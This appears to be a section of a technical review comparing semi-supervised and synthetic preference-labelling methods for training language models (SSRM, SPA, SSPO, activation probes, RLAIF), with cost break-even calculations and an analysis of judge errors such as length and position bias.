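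Improving the reward model helped the policy. He and colleagues used two versions of the Gemma-2B reward model to label the same data, then trained a raw Gemma-2B on each set of labels with DPO. The raw model scored 1.41 on MT-Bench before training. It scored 1.76 after training on labels from the version trained only on labelled pairs, and 2.29 with labels from the SSRM version. All three scores are very low on a 10-point scale, so they are weak evidence about models that anyone would deploy.

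The main obstacle in the running case is that the seed has only 2,000 labelled pairs. Even the smaller of He and colleagues' labelled sets was about 22 times as large, and they warn that a model trained on too few labels will produce poor pseudo-labels and pass its errors on. Lee and colleagues' comparison suggests that the problem is real. With 611 labelled pairs, their SSRM baseline had a length-controlled win rate of 14.9% on both Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, while DPO had 17.0% on Mistral and 12.1% on Llama. On MT-Bench, SSRM scored about 2 points below DPO on both models.

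Another drawback is that the filter keeps the pairs that are easy for the model, which teach it the least. It can also remove whole topics from the training set if the model's confidence on them is low.

### GRAM-R²: adding written reasons

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAM-R²*, extended self-training to reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing a response. Training such a model requires a rationale for every label, but few datasets include any. They therefore trained a second model to justify a given label, using 40,500 examples with human-written feedback.

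The justifying model writes several candidate rationales for each label. To avoid generic ones, Wang and colleagues scored each candidate z by

−log P(z | prompt, responses, label) / log P(z),

and preferred higher scores. Suppose a specific rationale has a log-probability of −50 in context and −200 on its own, while a vague one has −50 and −60. The scores are −0.25 and −0.83, so the specific one wins. Text that would be likely anywhere scores badly.

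Wang and colleagues first trained the reward model on a million labelled pairs with these added rationales. They then ran three rounds of self-training, each with half a million unlabelled examples from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. In each round, the reward model labelled the new pairs and the justifying model supplied the reasons. The researchers took a majority vote over repeated predictions, dropped labels below a confidence threshold and removed malformed rationales.

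The 8-billion-parameter version of GRAM-R² scored 85.7% on RM-Bench, a reward-model benchmark, compared with 79.2% for a generative reward model trained on the same labelled pairs. But the two models differ in their rationales as well as in the unlabelled data, so the 6.5-point gap reflects both differences. When Wang and colleagues varied the amount of training data, the largest gains came from adding the first half-million unlabelled examples to the million labelled ones. GRAM-R² is a way to build a general-purpose reward model that others can adapt. Someone with only 2,000 labels couldn't train such a model from scratch, but could use the finished one to label a pool of unlabelled examples.

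### Spreading 500 labels through a model's activations

In August 2026, Galatolo and Beloucif introduced an option that needs far fewer resources. They observe that a language model may represent the difference between good and bad responses internally even when it can't express it when used as a judge. They look for this difference in the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes while the model reads a text.

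The developer runs the model over each labelled response and records the activation vector h at the last token, in layers just past the middle of the network. A linear probe, which is about the simplest classifier there is, then learns to separate preferred responses from rejected ones:

f(h) = σ(w·h + b).

To label a new pair, the developer computes f for both responses and picks the one with the higher value. Since σ is increasing and b is the same for both, response a wins whenever w·(h_a − h_b) is positive. The method therefore only needs to find one direction in activation space that points towards better responses. Fitting the probe takes under a minute on one GPU. Labelling 50,000 pairs adds about 70% to the time for preference training, but Galatolo and Beloucif describe how to combine labelling with training and avoid most of this extra time.

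With 500 labels and Qwen 3 0.6B, the probe's labels were correct 57.7% of the time on HH-RLHF, 62.1% on UltraFeedback and 75.3% on Nectar. The same model was at chance on all three when prompted to judge, so its activations contain information about preferences that prompting did not elicit. Fine-tuning a classifier on the same 500 labels gave 56.5%, 57.2% and 85.5%, which is lower on the first two datasets but about 10 points higher on Nectar.

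The ceiling on HH-RLHF is probably higher than 63%, the approximate rate at which people agree with one another on its pairs. Galatolo and Beloucif use that rate to argue that the HH-RLHF figure is close to the ceiling. But two annotators who are each right 75.5% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, agree on 0.755² + 0.245² = 63% of pairs. A perfect probe would match either of them 75.5% of the time.

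To test whether labels this noisy are useful for training, the experimenters trained two policies with DPO on HH-RLHF, one on 500 original labels and the other on 50,000 labels from a probe trained on the same 500. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model judged both policies' answers to 500 prompts.

| Policy | Probe labels win | Original labels win | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 47.0% | 28.6% | +18.4 |
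| Gemma 3 4B | 38.0% | 37.6% | +0.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41.2% | 30.2% | +11.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.8% | 30.4% | +3.4 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 27.6% | 30.4% | −2.8 |

With 500 prompts, the margin of error on each difference is about 7 points, so the probe clearly helped two of the five models.

This comparison still mixes the effect of the labels with the effect of more text, because the probe-labelled policy trained on a hundred times as much. Galatolo and Beloucif also trained policies on the full dataset with random labels, which separates the two effects. With ties removed from the published figures, probe labels beat random ones by 5.0, 3.2, 6.6 and 5.4 points for the four larger models and lost by 3.4 for the smallest. None of these differences is larger than its margin of error. On Nectar, where the probe was more accurate, the advantage was 19 points for Qwen 3 14B and 29 for Llama 3.2 3B.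 Probe labels also clearly beat random ones in a small human evaluation on HH-RLHF, with four annotators and 250 response pairs. The labels probably help, but on a noisy dataset much of the apparent gain seems to come from training on more responses, regardless of how they are labelled.

Galatolo and Beloucif also looked for the number of original labels at which the probe stops being worthwhile. The probe-labelled policy won in four of five cases against policies trained on 1,000 original labels, but lost in all five against policies trained on 2,500. The break-even point therefore lies between 1,000 and 2,500 labels, a range that includes the running case's 2,000. Training the probe on all 2,000 labels instead of 500 would help, but perhaps not much, because performance rose only slowly beyond 500 examples. These results are for DPO, which handled the noisy labels worse than the other objectives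 in the study, so the break-even point may be higher with other objectives.

The method looks most promising when the target preferences are unusual. On PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries, a pretrained Llama model's activations differed on average between preferred and rejected responses, but differed much less after the usual instruction and preference training. Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that models aligned to mainstream preferences are poor judges of other groups' preferences. If they are right, a developer working with such a group should fit the probe to the pretrained model.

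### SSPO: a threshold for single responses

Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization (SSPO), from Lee and colleagues, labels responses that have no paired alternative. It compares each one with a hypothetical response whose reward equals a threshold δ. The real response is labelled a winner if its reward is higher and a loser if it is lower.

The reward here isn't DPO's. It comes from a related method called SimPO and is the response's average log-probability per token, multiplied by β:

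r(x, y) = (β / |y|) log π(y|x),

where |y| is the number of tokens. No reference model is needed. To set the threshold, SSPO estimates how the rewards of winning and losing responses in the labelled set are distributed, and chooses the δ that minimizes

P(winner) · P(r < δ | winner) + P(loser) · P(r > δ | loser),

which is the chance of putting a response on the wrong side. The experiments assume that half of the single responses are winners. Because rewards shift as the policy learns, SSPO re-estimates δ on every training batch and smooths it over time.

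Each pseudo-winner then contributes −log σ(r − δ) to the loss and each pseudo-loser −log σ(δ − r). The total loss moves gradually from the trusted labels to the pseudo-labels:

L = γ · L_labelled + (1 − γ) · L_pseudo, with γ = max(γ_min, e^(−λτ)),

where τ counts training steps. The minimum γ_min is the labelled set's share of the data, which is 611/21,397, or 2.9%, in the smaller experiment. For Mistral-7B, λ was 0.001, so the weight on the labelled pairs halves about every 690 steps until it reaches that minimum. The idea is to let the model learn to separate winners from losers before it relies on its own labels. The schedule itself makes only a small difference: with γ fixed at 0.5, the length-controlled win rate on Mistral-7B fell from 26.7% to 26.0%.

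The headline results look spectacular, at least for Mistral-7B. The table gives length-controlled win rates with 1% and 10% of UltraFeedback's labels.

| Method | Mistral-7B, 1% | Mistral-7B, 10% | Llama3-8B, 1% | Llama3-8B, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 17.0% | 18.0% | 12.1% | 13.0% |
| SPA | 18.2% | 19.1% | 13.4% | 14.5% |
| SSRM | 14.9% | 16.2% | 14.9% | 15.1% |
| SSPO | 26.7% | 30.0% | 14.8% | 20.7% |
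| DPO + fine-tuning on UltraChat | 26.5% | 29.5% | – | – |
| SimPO + fine-tuning on UltraChat | 25.1% | 27.3% | – | – |

With 1% of the labels, SSPO beat SPA by 8.5 points on Mistral-7B but by only 1.4 points on Llama3-8B, where SSRM did as well as SSPO. With 10% of the labels, SSPO had a clear lead on both models.

But SSPO also trained on 20,786 UltraChat responses that DPO did not use in the main comparison. The last two rows of the table come from an appendix in which Lee and colleagues gave DPO and SimPO the same responses as ordinary fine-tuning examples, with no pseudo-labels. DPO then reached 26.5%, which removes 9.5 points of SSPO's 9.7-point lead over plain DPO. The remaining 0.2 points is too small to be meaningful on 805 prompts. SimPO may be the fairer comparison because SSPO builds on it. Compared with SimPO trained on the same responses, the pseudo-labels appear to add 1.6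 points with 1% of the labels and 2.7 points with 10%. Lee and colleagues take these results as evidence that SSPO extracts preferences hidden in the unpaired data. A simpler reading is that UltraChat's responses are good and that training on them helps.

This is less surprising given how SSPO's update works. It raises the probability of responses above the threshold, just as fine-tuning does. The main difference is that SSPO also lowers the probability of responses below the threshold, and there isn't much to gain from that if most UltraChat responses are worth imitating.

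Lee and colleagues also ran a small synthetic test in which the "better" of two words was always the shorter. With 10 labelled pairs and 1,000 unpaired examples, SSPO reached 84.1% accuracy, against 74.3% for DPO. With half of the labels flipped, SSPO still reached 75.7%, which they present as robustness to noise. But no method can learn the rule from labels that are half wrong, because they carry no information about it. The accuracy must have come from something else, perhaps the starting model's tendencies or a lucky draw of 10 pairs. With 100 pairs and half of the labels flipped, accuracy fell to 56.3%.

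### What SSPO's theorem requires

Lee and colleagues support the threshold with a theorem. It assumes that the rewards of losing and winning responses have means μ_l and μ_w, with μ_w the larger, and that their distributions are sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values are at least as rare as under a normal distribution of a given variance. That variance is called the variance proxy, σ_l² for losers and σ_w² for winners. Take distances t₁ and t₂ such that

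n_L · [exp(−t₁² / 2σ_l²) + exp(−t₂² / 2σ_w²)] ≤ α.

If μ_l + t₁ = μ_w − t₂, then with probability at least 1 − α, every losing reward in the labelled set lies below this value and every winning reward lies above it. The proof bounds the probability that each reward is too far from its mean, then sums these bounds over all the pairs.

The condition is very demanding. Take 611 pairs, 95% confidence (α = 0.05) and the same variance proxy σ² for both distributions. The two distances can then be equal, and the condition becomes

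2 × 611 × exp(−t² / 2σ²) ≤ 0.05.

Solving for t gives t ≥ σ√(2 log 24,440), or about 4.5σ. The means have to be t₁ + t₂ apart, which is about 9σ. More labelled pairs require a larger gap, because every pair has to fall on the correct side. With 2,000 pairs, the gap would need to be 9.5σ.

For comparison, suppose that rewards are normally distributed and that a randomly chosen winner outscores a randomly chosen loser 75% of the time, which would be good for a model with so few labels. The mean rewards of winners and losers are then only about 0.95σ apart, and even the best threshold misclassifies about 32% of individual responses, compared with the 25% of pairs that the model ranks incorrectly.

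In Lee and colleagues' plots from a run on business data, the rewards for winning and losing responses overlap substantially at step 100. The distributions separate later, and Lee and colleagues rely on the schedule to protect training until then. They describe the theorem as a conceptual foundation for cases where the model has already learned to tell responses apart. The theorem is correct for those cases, but a developer with few labels most needs to establish that the model has reached that point.

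The guarantee is also limited to the rewards of the labelled pairs, but SSPO applies the threshold to unlabelled responses from UltraChat, which other models wrote for different prompts. SSPO also uses a single threshold for all prompts, and Bradley–Terry gives no reason to expect this to work, since it only compares responses to the same prompt. A good answer to a simple factual question is likely to have a higher average log-probability than a good poem, so the threshold may separate predictable text from unpredictable text as much as good from bad.

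### Choosing a method by the data at hand

| Unlabelled data | Method to try first | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | SPA | The policy ranks held-out seed pairs clearly better than chance |
| Prompts with two responses, hundreds of labels | A linear probe on activations | The probe does the same |
| Prompts with two responses, tens of thousands of labels | SSRM | Accuracy holds up in every category, as well as on average |
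| Single responses of good quality | DPO on the labelled pairs plus ordinary fine-tuning | The responses are worth imitating |
| Single responses of mixed quality | SSPO | It beats DPO plus fine-tuning on the same responses |

Developers can move data between these categories. A developer with single responses can have the policy write a second response to each prompt and then label the pairs, although a labeller may simply learn to recognize which response the policy wrote. A developer with pairs of old responses can keep only the prompts and run SPA on new responses from the current policy, which takes more computation but removes one source of mismatch.

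In the running case, with 2,000 labels and 58,000 bare prompts, SPA is the natural starting point. Comparing it with a probe on the same generated pairs takes little extra work, because both can use the policy that DPO has already trained on the seed. The developer can set aside 200 of the labelled pairs to test which method ranks them more accurately, though only a difference of several percentage points would mean much. Whichever method does better, the developer should also train one policy on the same generated pairs with random labels. If that policy does nearly as well, the synthetic labels aren't contributing much.

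## Whether synthetic labels can replace human ones: cost and direct comparisons

Labelling 58,000 pairs with a model makes sense only if it improves the policy more than spending the same money on human labels would. Comparing the two requires the price of each kind of label and an estimate of how many synthetic labels are needed to match one human label.

### What a label costs

Lee, Lim and colleagues, who developed SSPO, write that a human comparison takes an expert 5–10 minutes and can cost $10–30. They attribute these figures to Bai and colleagues and to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023). Neither appears to be the original source. Bai and colleagues hired crowdworkers, and in describing their data collection they give no price or time per comparison and say only that they tried to pay well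 above California's minimum wage. Casper and colleagues discuss the trade-off between cost and quality but don't give a price per comparison. The wage they mention is what OpenAI paid workers in Kenya, which was less than $2 an hour.

The figure also implies high wages, from $60 an hour ($10 for ten minutes) to $360 an hour ($30 for five minutes). Those rates are plausible for doctors or lawyers, but a crowdworker on $20 an hour would cost $1.70 to $3.30 for the same 5–10 minutes, so the figure is best treated as a guess about expert labels.

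*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) estimates the cost of human labels from Google Cloud's annotation prices, which were then $90 to $129 per 1,000 units of 50 words. A Reddit post with two candidate summaries averaged 304 words, so each comparison cost about $0.67, excluding the cost of training annotators. At the same rate, 600 words would cost about $1.31.

For a model label, they used GPT-4's price at the time, $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens. The prompt averaged 830 tokens and the model's reasoning 61. Because the order of the two responses can affect the verdict, the model judges each pair twice, once in each order:

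2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06) / 1,000 = $0.057.

That is about a twelfth of the human price. The same formula works for any model. With a current model priced at, say, $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, the label costs about 0.2 cents, or 2.2 cents if the model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each verdict.

| Labeller | Price per label | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, ten minutes at $60 an hour | $10 | Assumed wage |
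| Crowdworker, 304 words | $0.67 | Google Cloud's 2023 rate |
| GPT-4, short reasoning | $0.057 | 2023 rate |
| Cheaper model, 2,000 tokens of reasoning | $0.022 | Assumed rate |
| Cheaper model, short reasoning | $0.002 | Assumed rate |

Labels from SPA or the linear probe cost only computation.

### How often models and people agree

A judge that matches human labels 75% of the time could be excellent or mediocre, depending on how often people agree with each other. The table shows both rates where they are available.

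| Data | People with people | Model with people |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's comparisons of summaries | 73–77% | 78.0% |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | about 63% (both parts together) | 69.1% |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | about 63% (both parts together) | 72.1% |
| Cui and colleagues' 400 pairs, ties allowed | 54.7–58.1% | 59.7% |

The first three model figures come from Lee, Phatale and colleagues, who used PaLM 2 L, Google's largest PaLM 2 model, with the best of 11 prompts for each task. The comparison favors the model, which appears to match or beat the human rate everywhere. For the summaries, Lee and colleagues kept only pairs on which the human annotator was very confident, and these are probably easier than average. The 63% for HH-RLHF comes from about 320 pairs, so its margin of error is about 5 points. That sample may also have been unusually hard, since Bai and colleagues' reward models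 were several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

A model can agree with human labels more often than people agree with each other, because it can avoid individual annotators' mistakes. Lee, Phatale and colleagues trained a reward model from PaLM 2 XS, a much smaller model, on the crowdworkers' labels. It matched held-out human labels 76.0% of the time on helpfulness and 72.1% on harmlessness. The large prompted model scored about 7 points lower on helpfulness, but there was no gap on harmlessness.

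Synthetic labels should also be compared with simple baselines. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had people compare answers from Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B to 100 AlpacaEval instructions. A panel of three models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3) agreed with the human verdict on 74% of them, with a margin of error of about 9 points. But people preferred the larger model's answer 63% of the time, so always choosing that answer would have given 63% agreement, only 11 points below the panel.

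Agreement between people and models varies considerably by task and labeller. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which the two disagreed on up to 10%, 22% and 46% of items. For the summaries, agreement was 78.0% for PaLM 2 L, 73.8% for PaLM 2 S and 62.7% for PaLM 2 XS. Using more computation per label doesn't reliably raise agreement. Asking PaLM 2 L to reason before answering usually raised it a little, but adding eight worked examples to the prompt lowered it from 77.4% to 69.8%. Averaging over 16 sampled chains of reasoning lowered it from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how random the sampling was.

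### Training on human labels and on model labels

Developers want a better policy, and agreement is only a proxy for that. Lee, Phatale and colleagues compared policies directly by running the same training pipeline twice, once with human labels (RLHF) and once with labels from PaLM 2 L (reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF). Both runs used the same response pairs, with 92,000 comparisons of summaries and more than 40,000 each for helpful and harmless dialogue. Both trained a PaLM 2 XS reward model and then a PaLM 2 XS policy. PaLM 2 L's labels were probabilities, such as 60% for one response and 40% for the other, while each human label just picked one response.

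Three human raters then ranked the policies' responses to each prompt. The ranking task did not show which policy each response came from. The table gives win rates, with estimates for responses of equal length in brackets.

| Comparison | Summarization | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF against the SFT model | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
| RLHF against the SFT model | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
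| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |

No difference between RLAIF and RLHF here was statistically significant. The study had about 2,000 rated prompts in total, so it could have missed a difference of a few points on any one task. Length explains much of the improvement in summarization, about equally for both kinds of label.

For harmless dialogue, raters judged each response separately and considered 88% of RLAIF's responses harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the SFT model. This is the clearest win for model labels, but a policy that refused every request would score 100%. Bai and colleagues found that helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict, so much that reward models trained on one did much worse than chance on the other. A fuller comparison would check whether the RLAIF policy was still useful.

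Reward models trained on human labels predicted held-out human preferences better than those trained on synthetic labels on every task (79.3% against 74.2% for summaries, 76.0% against 67.8% for helpfulness, and 72.1% against 69.7% for harmlessness), but the policies trained with the human-label models were no better. It is unclear why. Part of those models' advantage may have come from learning the habits of the particular annotators who labelled both the training and test data, which would not help with a different group of raters. If so, accuracy on held-out human labels overstates the value of human labels, and a developer comparing the two kinds should also compare the policies they produce.

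AlpacaFarm, which Dubois and colleagues released in 2023, uses language models to simulate human preferences so that researchers can compare training methods cheaply. The methods ranked in much the same order with simulated labels as with human ones. This supports using model labels to choose a method, which is easier than replacing human labels in the final training run. Lee, Lim and colleagues object that such labels can pass on the labelling model's biases.

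Galatolo and Beloucif's more recent comparison is less favourable to synthetic labels, because 2,500 human labels always beat 50,000 from a probe. The probe was a much weaker labeller than PaLM 2 L. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* used equal numbers of human and model labels, so it tests whether model labels are as good as human ones when a developer has plenty of either. Galatolo and Beloucif's test is closer to the position of a developer with 2,000 human labels.

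### How much comes from a stronger labeller

In the main RLAIF experiment, a large model labelled data for a small one, so some of the gain could come from the large model's ability, just as a small model improves by imitating a large one's answers.

In many pipelines, a weaker model such as GPT-3.5 wrote the answers for supervised fine-tuning, and GPT-4 then provided the preference labels. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) found that using a stronger model for the labels than for the answers accounted for nearly all of the improvement from the preference stage. Simply fine-tuning on answers written by GPT-4 worked better than the existing pipelines.

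A developer who can afford labels from a strong model should therefore try buying answers from it too. At the assumed price of $5 per million output tokens, a 400-token answer costs about 0.2 cents, roughly the same as a label. If fine-tuning on those answers works as well as preference training, the labels aren't adding much.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues have evidence that the labeller doesn't always need to be stronger than the policy. They repeated the summarization experiment with a labeller the same size as the policy, PaLM 2 XS. Raters preferred the resulting policy to the SFT model 68% of the time, compared with 71% when PaLM 2 L supplied the labels. After adjusting for length, both figures were 59%.

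This is surprising, because the small model's labels agreed with people only 62.7% of the time. Averaging the two verdicts on each pair may help explain it. On 56% of pairs, PaLM 2 XS chose the same position both times, whichever response was there. Averaging gives these pairs a label nearer 50%, so they influence the reward model less. The most influential labels come from pairs on which the small model was consistent, and these labels are probably more accurate.

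In another of their experiments, two sets of PaLM 2 L labels, made with different prompts, agreed with human labels 76.1% and 78.0% of the time. Raters preferred the policy trained on the second set 59% of the time, or 55% after adjusting for length. This 2-point improvement in agreement made a visible difference, even though a 15-point drop in a different experiment made almost none. With so few policies, some of this may be chance, but it suggests that label agreement is at best a rough guide to the trained policy's quality.

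### Tasks on which human labels matter more

Developers can often check answers in mathematics and code directly, by comparing them with a known solution or running tests. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats such checkable rewards as an alternative to preferences. These checks are better than human or synthetic labels. Where a check covers only part of the task, human labels aren't necessarily the right standard. Casper and colleagues cite one study in which people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries, and another in which people overlooked security flaws in code written with an AI assistant.

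The evidence for replacing human labels is strongest for summarization and everyday helpfulness, where standards are widely shared and the internet has many examples of good and bad answers.

Human labels cost the most in expert domains, so synthetic labels could save the most there, but the evidence is thin. Lee, Phatale and colleagues themselves advise using trained human experts as the gold standard in medicine, law and employment. Lee, Lim and colleagues tested SPA on a medical model with 1,093 labelled pairs. Compared with DPO on the labelled pairs alone, SPA raised the raw win rate from 4.8% to 10.1% but lowered the length-controlled rate from 8.7% to 6.7%. The policy had probably learned to write longer answers. On a second medical model, SPA raised the length-controlled rate from 2.6% to 4.3%. Both models were tested on AlpacaEval 2.0, which consists of general instructions, so neither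 result shows whether their medical advice improved.

People can disagree about values without anyone being mistaken. If 60% of users prefer a blunt answer and 40% a gentle one, the best possible label agrees with only 60% of them, and a policy trained on it will serve the other 40% badly. Human labels don't automatically solve this. Casper and colleagues point out that standard reward models treat disagreement as noise, so the majority's preference prevails, and that annotators are rarely typical of users. About half of the annotators in one OpenAI project were Filipino or Bangladeshi, and about half were between 25 and 34. But when several people label each pair, a developer can at least see the split, whereas one model's labels don't reveal it unless the model's probabilities happen to match the population's.

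Scores from a model prompted to play different people are a possible substitute for human labels. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) had a model score answers as 14 personas, including a professor, a chief executive and a child. They trained a small model to predict these scores from the ratings of ten AI judges. It explained 69% of the variation in the "student" scores but only 44% in the "child" scores. It explained about 58% when each score came from a randomly chosen persona and about 70% when they averaged all 14 personas' scores. An average is easier to predict than an individual, which is one reason good agreement with a consensus may hide poor agreement with particular groups. Because a model played every persona, the experiment doesn't measure how closely any of them resembles real people.

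### Whether a synthetic label adds information

The main objection to synthetic labels is that they record a model's preferences rather than people's. Lee, Lim and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which an imperfectly aligned model passes on its biases. Casper and colleagues add that AI feedback still depends on people, who write the training data and prompts, and that someone must first make sure the labelling model is aligned.

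The objection has a precise form. Let H be what people prefer, M the labelling model after all its training, X the prompts and responses in the pool, and Z the synthetic labels. The model computes Z from X, perhaps with some random sampling, and consults nobody. Therefore

I(H; Z | M, X) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For someone who already has the model and the pool, the labels contain no further information about people. This applies to 58,000 labels as much as to one.

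If M is a different model from the policy, its labels can still transfer M's knowledge to the policy. The objection is therefore strongest for self-annotation, where the policy and the labeller are the same model. Collecting more labels from a model also can't correct that model's bias. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes AI feedback as replacing the human probability that one response beats another with an AI probability. If people prefer the shorter of two answers 60% of the time and the model picks it 40% of the time, more model labels give a more precise estimate of 40%.

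However, a model may contain information that it doesn't use when it writes. The equation limits how much the labels can reveal about people, not how much a policy's behaviour can improve. For example, a model might recognize clear answers but write them only some of the time. If it labels its own responses and is then trained on those labels, it writes clear answers more often, even though the labels add no new information about what people want.

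Lee, Phatale and colleagues provide good evidence for this. In a variant called direct RLAIF, they skipped the reward model and had a language model score each response from 1 to 10 during training. The reward was the average score, weighted by the probability the model gave to each number:

s(y|x) = Σ i · P(i | y, x), summed over i from 1 to 10,

which they then rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. For helpful dialogue, the scoring model was the very model from which the policy started. Human raters nevertheless preferred the trained policy's responses to the original's 66% of the time. The only new information about people was a short instruction to reward helpfulness and honesty, so most of the gain must have come from what the model already knew. Part of it may reflect longer answers: in summarization, adjusting for length cut direct RLAIF's win rate from 74% to 65%. Galatolo and Beloucif's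 probe supports the same reply, since it found preferences in the activations of models that did no better than chance as judges.

Other results fit the objection. Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding model didn't improve at mathematics, where it lacked the knowledge to grade itself. When Lee, Phatale and colleagues added AI labels to a full set of human ones, the policy didn't improve, as one would expect if the human labels already contained everything useful. Galatolo and Beloucif found that training on mainstream preferences made a model worse at representing other groups' preferences, so labelling may draw out little about those preferences from such a model.

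Both sides seem to be right about different preferences. Synthetic labels can reflect standards that are common in the model's training data, such as clarity, relevance and politeness, but they can't reflect one company's customers' dislike of bullet points unless the human seed labels include enough examples of it. The seed labels are therefore most valuable where users differ from the general public, which is also where a developer has most reason to doubt a model's labels.

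### A break-even calculation for the running case

Suppose a human label costs h and a synthetic one m, and that each synthetic label improves the policy as much as a fraction k of a human label. The developer labels N pairs and pays F for an audit sample. The synthetic labels are the better purchase if

N · m + F < N · k · h, or equivalently m < k · h − F/N.

The hard part is estimating k, the number of human labels that one synthetic label is worth. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* found that equal numbers of human and model labels gave equally good policies, which suggests a k of about 1. But the true k could be lower, because an extra label adds little when there are already tens of thousands, so fewer human labels might have done just as well. In Galatolo and Beloucif's experiment, 50,000 probe labels were worth between 1,000 and 2,500 human ones for most of the policies, so k was between 0.02 and 0.05.

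The table gives the most that a developer should pay per synthetic label when N is 58,000 and people label 200 audit pairs.

| Price of a human label | Cost of the audit | k = 0.02 | k = 0.05 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.67 (crowdworker) | $134 | $0.011 | $0.031 | $0.67 |
| $10 (expert) | $2,000 | $0.17 | $0.47 | $9.97 |

At GPT-4's 2023 price of 5.7 cents per label, labelling the pool would cost about $3,300. The same money would buy about 4,900 crowdworker labels, but at k = 0.05 the synthetic labels are worth only 2,900 of those, so the developer would do better to hire people. At 0.2 cents per label, the pool would cost about $130 to label, and synthetic labels are worth buying even at k = 0.02. If the alternative is expert labels at $10 each, synthetic labels are worth buying even at the 2023 price, provided that they are as useful in the expert domain as they were in general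 chat.

For SPA, m is close to zero. In Lee, Lim and colleagues' comparison, SPA with 611 labelled pairs had slightly higher length-controlled win rates than DPO with 6,113, on both Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B. The 5,502 labels that SPA did without would cost about $3,700 from crowdworkers or $55,000 from experts paid $10 a label, which gives a rough estimate of what SPA's synthetic labels are worth. But GPT-4 models both supplied the labels and judged the answers, so the saving may be smaller for a developer whose users' preferences differ from GPT-4's. A $134 audit before training on the whole pool would show how closely the policy's rankings match those users' own.

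## How synthetic labels fail, and how to notice

The usefulness of synthetic labels depends on the kind of errors the labeller makes as well as how often it makes them. A developer can make up for random errors with more labels, but if the labeller errs systematically, for example by favouring longer responses, the policy learns the same bias.

### Random and systematic errors

Let d be the true difference in reward between two responses, so that a clean label favours the first with probability p = σ(d). Now suppose each label has a chance η of pointing the wrong way, whatever the pair contains. The probability that the label favours the first response becomes

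q = (1 − η)p + η(1 − p) = η + (1 − 2η)p.

Fisher information measures how much one label reveals about d. It is the squared rate at which the label's probability changes with d, divided by the label's variance. For a clean label the rate is p(1 − p) and the variance is also p(1 − p), so the information is p(1 − p). Random flips multiply the rate by 1 − 2η and change the variance to q(1 − q). The noisy label therefore carries this share of a clean label's information:

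(1 − 2η)² · p(1 − p) / [q(1 − q)].

Near zero margin, p and q are both about 1/2, the last fraction is 1, and the share is simply (1 − 2η)².

| Flip rate η | (1 − 2η)² | Clean labels that 58,000 noisy ones are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | 37,120 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 14,500 |
| 35% | 0.09 | 5,220 |
| 40% | 0.04 | 2,320 |

The last two rows apply to SPA, because Razin and colleagues' implicit reward models ranked only 60–65% of UltraFeedback-style pairs correctly. The figures are upper limits, because when one response is clearly better, q is closer to 1/2 than p is and the fraction falls below 1. At a true margin of 3 and a flip rate of 25%, a noisy label is worth about 6% of a clean one.

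Random flips preserve the ranking as long as η is below 50%, because the better response still wins more often than it loses. They only shrink the margin the model learns, and some robust objectives correct for this.

Unlike random errors, systematic errors don't average out as labels are added. Suppose people don't care about length, but the labeller picks the longer of two equally good responses 55% of the time, a margin of 0.2 in log-odds. Near zero margin, each label carries information of 1/4, so an estimate from n labels has a standard error of 2/√n. With 100 labels the standard error is 0.2, and the bias is hard to tell from noise. With 58,000 it is 0.008, and the model learns a reward for length that is 24 standard errors from the true value of zero.

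A developer can tell random errors from systematic ones by splitting the audit sample. Suppose the labeller is wrong on 25% of 200 audit pairs, with errors on 10% of the 100 pairs where people chose the longer response and 40% of the 100 where they chose the shorter. The 30-point difference is well outside its 11-point margin of error, so the errors are not random with respect to length. The developer can also split the sample by topic, language or the model that wrote the response.

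Position bias, a judge's tendency to favour whichever response comes first, can be either kind. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judge models with human annotators on 2,205 response pairs in seven languages. On average, judges kept only 64.8% of their verdicts when the two responses were swapped. They chose the first slot in both orders 15.0% of the time and the second slot 4.2% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 kept 87.4% of its verdicts, while Qwen2.5-7B kept 31.1%. Qwen3-32B had almost no net preference for either slot but still changed its verdict on about a third of pairs.

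If the developer shuffles the order, a judge that always picks the same slot mislabels about half of those pairs at random. If the new policy's response always comes first, a judge that always picks the first slot systematically rewards the new policy. Judging each pair in both orders, as Lee, Phatale and colleagues did, addresses both problems. SPA avoids them because it scores each response separately.

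### Preference for length

People often like longer answers too, so a high share of wins for the longer response doesn't prove bias. The useful comparison is with people's choices on the same pairs. Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators chose the longer response in 60.2% of comparisons and the judges in 64.9%, with ten of the twelve judges above the human rate. On overall quality, the judges' excess was about zero when the lengths differed by less than 25%, but 9.1 points when one response was at least twice as long as the other. (Longer answers also differ in content, so the excess may not be due to length alone.)

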